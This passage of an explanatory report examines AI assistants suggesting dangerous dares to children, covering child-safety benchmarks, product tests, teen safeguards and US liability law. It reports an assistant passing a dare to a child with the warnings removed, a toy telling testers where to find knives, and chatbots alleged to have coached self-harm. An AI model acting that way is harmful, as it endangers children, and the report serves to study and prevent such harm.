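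The models scored much higher when they were told that the user was a child. Without any clue to the user's age, average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. With an instruction giving the age as seven to 11, every model scored above 3.8 and the best reached 4.98. Some of this gain comes from the scoring method, which penalised adult language even when nothing indicated that a child was asking. A low score when no age was given therefore doesn't mean that the answer was dangerous.

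The factual errors are more relevant to dares, because they were concentrated in the questions about physical health. Across all categories, errors rose from 3.4% to 7.6% of answers when the wording hinted that a child was asking, possibly because the models oversimplified. For a dare involving electricity, a dry but correct answer could be better than a friendly, easily understood one that is wrong.

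A child may also keep asking, so *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) used simulated children in 1,200 conversations, and Arif and colleagues ran conversations of five questions each. In one scenario, a child hears older pupils use an unfamiliar phrase and keeps asking what it means, much as a child might ask about the name of a dare. Response quality often fell as the conversations went on, mainly because models gave generic refusals and became less supportive. Harmful information didn't generally become more common. A generic refusal is better than harmful information, but a child who gets one may look for the answer somewhere else.

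A project called KORA comes closest to naming dares. It lists "dangerous stunts" under violence and physical harm, one of three risks in its category for physical and legal safety. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that models failed in nearly half of KORA's scenarios on average. Scores for physical and legal safety rose by 27 points when the researchers told the models the child's age. The category also covers self-harm, drugs and gambling, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from stunts.

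Results from other areas of child safety can't fill the gap. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on grooming, sextortion, emotional dependence and similar risks. Claude Fable 5 gave unacceptable answers to 2.3% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 to 58%. But in KORA's tests, GPT-5.4 was near the top for physical and legal safety. A model may be poor at refusing to help a groomer but fairly good at warning a child about physical danger, or the two teams may have scored answers differently.

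| Test | Models | Size | Closest category to dares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khoo and colleagues | 6 | 299 questions | Danger, 50 questions |
| Jiao and colleagues | 8 | 200 prompts | Unethical or unsafe actions, 4 prompts |
| Arif and colleagues | 13 | 500 questions | Physical health and safety, 50 questions |
| Herlin | 32 | 25 kinds of risk | Violence and physical harm, including stunts |
| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | 7 | 500 prompts | None |

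These results also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4 in the tests by Krishna-Kumar and colleagues. Newer models don't always score higher, though, and Herlin reports that GPT-5.4 scored lower overall than the older GPT-5.2. The figures for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku are now mostly of historical interest.

Researchers could fill much of the gap with a simple test. They could ask current assistants for "a challenge to do" several thousand times, with and without web search, from accounts of different ages, and count how often the answers contain a dangerous act, a warning or a safe suggestion. They should also include questions from children about specific dares, because a model that refuses to discuss dares would look safe when asked for a challenge but be no use to these children.

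### Tests of the products children use

Most of these benchmarks send questions straight to a model, while a child uses an app with its own filters, settings and search tools. In May and June 2026, Common Sense Media tested Google's AI search features, AI Overview and AI Mode, through accounts registered to an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. Its researchers ran more than 2,600 searches and conversations and gave both features the worst possible rating.

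None of the seven test plans covered dares. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets out five "Red Lines" for severe harm, which don't mention dares either, though the one on dangerous substances might apply to a dare to swallow something poisonous.

Two of the findings are still relevant to the Alexa problem. The researchers saw no meaningful difference between the answers for the 11-year-old and those for the 15-year-old, so Google's system doesn't seem to have adjusted its answers to a child's age. The answers also changed from one search to the next, so a parent who checks the system's answer about a dare may see a warning that their child doesn't get.

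Google disputes the findings. Its spokesman told Axios that the queries were "ambiguous and contrived" and that the company couldn't reproduce the results (*Google's AI search fails child-safety tests*, 2026). Children do ask ambiguous questions, and "a challenge to do" was one of them, though the complaint about contrived queries is partly valid for an overall rating. Common Sense Media receives money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which have ties to Google's competitors. It says its funders have no role in the testing, and it has criticised ChatGPT and Claude too.

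KORA has also tested 11 consumer apps with simulated users aged 10 to 17, running four conversations per app for each of its 26 risks. Four conversations about violence and physical harm could reveal an app that fails often, but not one that suggests a dangerous stunt once in a thousand requests.

AI toys deserve separate tests because they are made for younger children, who may use them alone. In late 2025 the American consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o, had told testers where to find matches and knives in a home. This suggests that a company can put a general-purpose model into a toy for small children without adequately protecting them from physical danger, although the example didn't involve a dare.

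### Generated images and the Sora feed

The "AI homeless man" prank of 2025 was a trend that depended on image generators. People made realistic pictures of a homeless man inside their home, sent them to parents or partners as if he were really there, and posted the panicked replies. Some recipients called the police, and several police forces asked people to stop. The person making the picture took little physical risk, but other people's reactions could be dangerous, since officers might rush to what they believed was a break-in.

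Image generators can help a challenge spread by making it easy to join in. In the earlier invented example, a dare with 8,000 views per video led to only about 460 videos in ten rounds. If an image generator made viewers 50% more likely to post a copy, the dare would lead to more than 3,200 videos, even with the same recommender system.

A teenager who can fake a dangerous physical dare has less reason to do it for real, and could still get the views. But a convincing fake in which the teenager walks away unhurt may persuade someone else that the dare is survivable.

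OpenAI faced this problem with Sora, an app that let people generate short videos and showed them in a feed. Before the app closed, its feed rules excluded dangerous challenges that minors were likely to imitate. This rule was sensible, but like TikTok's ban, it could work only if software or moderators recognised a video as a dare. By December 2025 OpenAI had also extended its parental controls to the app, according to the company's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

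OpenAI could refuse to make the video, one advantage it had over TikTok, which usually first sees a dare after someone has filmed it. That advantage disappears once people upload videos made with other companies' tools.

### What AI companies do for users under 18

OpenAI's protections for teenagers explicitly mention viral challenges. Under its principles for users under 18, published in December 2025, the company's models should take extra care with dangerous activities, offer safer alternatives and encourage teenagers to seek help from people they trust. Given a request like the one to Alexa, a model would suggest a different challenge, which is probably better than refusing and leaving a bored child to look elsewhere.

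Applying these rules requires identifying which users are under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates this from the age a user gives, how old the account is, when the user is active and how they use the service. If the model estimates that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT reduces their exposure to several kinds of content, including viral challenges that could encourage risky behaviour. ChatGPT also uses these safer settings when the estimate is uncertain, and an adult can lift them by proving their age with a selfie. This default is reasonable because treating an adult as a child is a small inconvenience compared with the harm the opposite mistake could do. Models also do much better on the benchmarks when they are given a child's age, which suggests that the approach is worth trying.

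OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026) again listed "risky viral challenges" among the areas with stronger safeguards. A month later, the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, with these protections on by default for users aged 13 to 17. Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

The main gap is that OpenAI hasn't shown how well its safeguards work for dangerous challenges. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company has begun publishing evaluations for under-18s, covering self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. Dangerous challenges aren't on the list, although the company says it protects teenagers from them.

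TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that age prediction can be wrong, changes to parental controls may not take effect immediately, and parents can't read their child's conversations. The Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit group, tested the earlier parental controls in November 2025 with a simulated teenager's account and found that enforcement was delayed and the account was exposed to risky content. That test came before ChatGPT for Teens, so the current version may do better.

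Age prediction is also likely to work worst where families share a device or an account. If a father uses ChatGPT for work all day and his ten-year-old borrows it for five minutes, nearly all the signals point to an adult. The teenage service isn't designed for ten-year-olds anyway, yet many of the children in the blackout cases were under 13. None of the alerts OpenAI describes is specifically about dares, so a parent may not be notified if their child asks about one.

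Other companies' measures are less specific. Google turns on its SafeSearch filter by default for under-18s, but Common Sense Media says the filter mainly removes explicit material such as pornography. Parents can switch off the separate Gemini chatbot, but they can't remove the AI answers from Google Search without blocking the whole search engine. Courts may force some changes. TechRepublic reports that in August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those for its AI chatbots.

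### One child or millions

A dangerous answer from an assistant normally reaches one person, while a feed can show a clip to millions. The difference is smaller if the assistant repeats the same mistake with many users.

Suppose a million children ask an assistant for a challenge, and one child in 100 who hears a dangerous dare tries it. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Children who hear a dangerous dare | Attempts |
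|---|---|---|
| The assistant suggests one in 1,000 answers | 1,000 | 10 |
| The assistant gives the same dangerous answer every time | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

A model that varies its answers might produce the first result. A system that retrieves the same web page whenever it gets the same question could produce the second, though no single answer would look like a mass event. For comparison, the clip in the earlier example had 10 million viewers and led to 1,000 attempts, assuming one viewer in 10,000 would try the dare.

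We don't know whether a child is more likely to copy an assistant or a clip. The girl who spoke to Alexa had asked for something to do right away, and children may trust a device that their parents put in the kitchen. But a spoken suggestion doesn't show another child enjoying the dare, and it comes with no likes. In the study of the cinnamon challenge, expected approval from other people was the best predictor of taking part.

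An assistant's mistakes should be easier to correct than a trend is to stop. Amazon could change one answer for everyone, whereas a platform has to find thousands of copies of a video under different names. But somebody has to notice the mistake first. Millions of people can see a popular clip, and some will report it, while a private conversation may have no witness except the child. Companies could search their records for requests like the girl's and check a sample of the answers, instead of waiting for another parent to overhear a dangerous one.

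## Who is liable when an AI system itself suggests the dare?

No court appears to have ruled on an injury from a dare that an AI system suggested. Under US law, a company whose model generates the dare probably has less protection than one whose feed shows a user's video, because Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided. Liability is hardest to determine when an assistant quotes a web page, as Alexa did.

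### One dare, three routes

Suppose a ten-year-old girl hurts herself attempting a dare. She may have seen it in a stranger's video in her feed. Or she may have asked an AI assistant for a challenge, and it read out a sentence from a news site or made up a dare itself.

| | Feed plays a user's video | Assistant quotes a web page | Model composes the dare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provided the dare? | The user | The site that published the page | At least partly the company |
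| What did the company add? | The choice to show it to this girl | The choice of sentence, and the loss of any warnings around it | The wording, and perhaps the idea |
| Did the company's own expression contribute to the harm? | Yes on *Anderson*'s reasoning, no on most other courts' | Arguable | Yes, if the output counts as expression |
| Does Section 230 apply? | No in the Third Circuit, yes in most other courts | Unclear | Probably not |

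When a feed recommends a dare, the platform's liability depends on whether the court follows *Anderson* and treats the recommendation as the platform's own expression. A family suing over a dare that a model composed doesn't need to rely on *Anderson*, because the company wasn't passing on a user's post.

### Why generated text probably falls outside Section 230

Section 230 doesn't protect a company from claims over information it helped to create or develop, even "in part". A company that trains a model and shapes how it answers seems at least partly responsible for a new sentence the model produces.

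At the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch discussed whether Section 230 protects content that AI generates. The family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks had sued over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. Section 230's definitions cover software that picks, chooses, analyses or digests content, which Gorsuch thought described search engines. But AI now "generates poetry, it generates polemics", he said, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Gonzalez v. Google Oral Argument*. He thought this went beyond picking and digesting, and so was "not protected". He was stating an assumption in a question about YouTube, so the remark shows only how one justice was inclined to read the law.

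Matt Perault, then at the University of North Carolina, made a similar argument in Lawfare and debated it there with Jess Miers of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group.

The contrary argument is that a model only rearranges what other people have written, at a user's request. The law's definitions also cover software that reorganises, translates or digests content, and summarising a news story is close to digesting it. Sometimes the user clearly provides the dangerous part, as when a boy types out a dare and asks the model to make it sound more exciting.

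This argument works better for summaries than for the girl's request. She asked for a challenge and supplied nothing dangerous. If the model combined heights and speed in a way that nobody had posted, no other person provided the dare. Even if the model drew on a well-known dare, the words "in part" mean the company can share responsibility with the people whose writing the model used.

On 24 March 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, issued two rulings that come close to a controlled comparison between amplifying content and generating it. Both cases concerned fraudulent Facebook ads for Chinese penny stocks. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads, and Seeborg held that Section 230 protected the company. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated some of the false text and images, and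 he rejected the Section 230 defence. He accepted that the scammers had inspired the language but called it "still the creation of Meta".

Goldman suggests in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) that, on one reading of *Bouck*, Section 230 protects a model's output only if it repeats existing material word for word. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, call the court's view of AI-generated ads unprecedented.

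*Bouck* should help the girl's family, because the scammers gave Meta's tool much more material than she gave the assistant. But Seeborg was taking the plaintiffs' allegations as true, and in June he dismissed the case because federal securities law barred the claims. Other judges may also disagree with him about AI. Still, Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen of the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson (2026) see courts becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when a company asks them to dismiss a case.

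### Why quoting a web page is the hard case

Alexa took its sentence about the penny challenge from a news site, which is an argument for protection. In the *Gonzalez* hearing, even the family's lawyer accepted that a search engine isn't liable for a defamatory snippet it copies from a page, because it didn't write the snippet. Alexa's answer would also pass Goldman's word-for-word test.

But the news site had described the dare to warn parents. The sentence became a suggestion only when Alexa offered it, without the warnings, to a child who wanted something to do.

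In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit gave the example of a website that deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork. The website would lose its protection because its edit made the message defamatory, but would keep it if it only trimmed a message for length. Alexa's extract resembles both kinds of edit, because it left the sentence intact but dropped the words telling people not to try the dare.

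*Anderson* doesn't settle this question, because Judge Shwartz relied on the fact that Nylah hadn't asked for the video and left open how the ruling would apply to search results. An assistant usually answers a request, so Amazon could argue that Alexa was working like a search engine.

That argument is good if a child asks what the penny challenge is and gets an accurate description. It is weaker if she asks for "a challenge to do", because she leaves the choice to the assistant, as a child who opens TikTok leaves it to the For You page. Shwartz also suggests that an algorithm may count as expressive if the company's own standards or preferences govern its choices. Companies often give their assistants detailed rules about what to tell children, so by this reasoning the assistants' answers could count as the companies' own expression.

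Current assistants usually summarise several pages, so a word-for-word test is a poor choice. An assistant could lose protection for paraphrasing the article with its warning, but keep it for reading out the dangerous sentence alone. A better test would be whether the danger came from the page or from how the assistant used it. The assistant would then be protected if it faithfully summarised a page that recommends a dare, but not if it turned a warning into a recommendation.

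### Garcia, Raine and the chatbot suicide cases

Even if Section 230 does not block a family's lawsuit, the family must still show that the company did something wrong and that this caused the injury. The closest cases involving minors concern suicide rather than dares, and none appears to have produced a final judgment on whether a chatbot company is liable.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app. On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the case go ahead.

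The company argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output, partly because users have a right to receive it. The National Law Review reports that the judge let the company rely on its users' rights. But according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory. Payne (2025) writes in *In lawsuit over teen’s death, judge rejects arguments* that she rejected the argument "for now".

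According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, she also held that the app was a product so long as the alleged defect was in its design and not in ideas or expressions within it. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle.

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' claims include strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including theirs, according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. Only two of the eight cases described in the motion to coordinate involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's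 *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

Families are still filing suits. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. A North Carolina couple are suing Google, alleging that their 13-year-old daughter used its Gemini chatbot on a school laptop and that it coached her on a suicide plan (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

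### What carries over to dares

The distinction between design and expression in *Garcia* would matter greatly in a case about a dare. If the girl's parents objected only to the words of the dare, the company could reply that the lawsuit was over an idea. The parents would have a stronger case if they argued that the app failed to respond to signs that the user was a child, or had no check for physical danger.

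The allegations about addiction and flattery carry over less well, since a single answer could be enough to pass on a dare. But causation may be easier to prove if the company kept the conversation, because the record would show what the girl asked, what the assistant replied and when. The British parents suing TikTok have no comparable record of what their children saw.

A company may also struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the danger. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That argument would be less convincing for a dare, because OpenAI's own rules for teenagers list viral challenges as a risk.

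The family could still lose on First Amendment grounds. Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that courts have consistently dismissed claims blaming media companies for speech that led minors to harm, and AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* agrees that many precedents support this. In *DeFilippo v. NBC* (1982), for example, Rhode Island's top court ruled against the parents of a 13-year-old who died after imitating a stunt on *The Tonight Show*.

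By contrast, California's top court upheld a verdict against a radio station in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). The station's contest had led teenagers to race each other by car, and another driver died. An assistant that answers a child's request by telling her to do something dangerous seems closer to the contest than to the television show, because it directly invites her to act. A judge who followed *Garcia* might not need to make this comparison, since the First Amendment protects the output only if it is speech.

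### California's chatbot laws

California has passed two laws on companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship. ChatGPT probably qualifies, but the AI that writes answers at the top of a search page may not.

SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The law has no duties specific to dares. It exempts stand-alone voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship or produce answers likely to provoke an emotional response (California Legislature's *SB243*), so it probably wouldn't have covered the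 2021 version of Alexa.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and that OpenAI supported it. The law's main duties begin on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) never mentions dares or challenges, but several of its provisions could apply to them.

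| What the company must do | Would this cover a dangerous dare? | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk of harm to children, including foreseeable physical harm, and take reasonable steps to reduce it | Yes | Public prosecutors |
| Add protective features related to the risks it has identified | Yes, if it identified dares as a risk | Prosecutors and harmed families |
| Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot encouraging self-harm, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating or harm to others | Only if a court counts the dare as one of these | Prosecutors and harmed families |

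A child who tries the penny challenge wants to see sparks, not to hurt herself, so a court may well decide that the dare isn't self-harm. Her family would then rely on the duty to add protective features, which depends on the company's own risk assessment. If the company had overlooked dares, the family might have no claim under Adam's Law, although prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence and $15,000 for an intentional violation. The family could still bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim, because the law leaves those in place.

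The first independent audits aren't due until 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

Adam's Law also requires companies to keep some records for at least three years if they know that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. This could spare families the problem in the Sweeney case, where TikTok had deleted some of the boy's data. But the duty covers only conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it, so a company might still be allowed to delete the conversation in which its chatbot suggested a dare.
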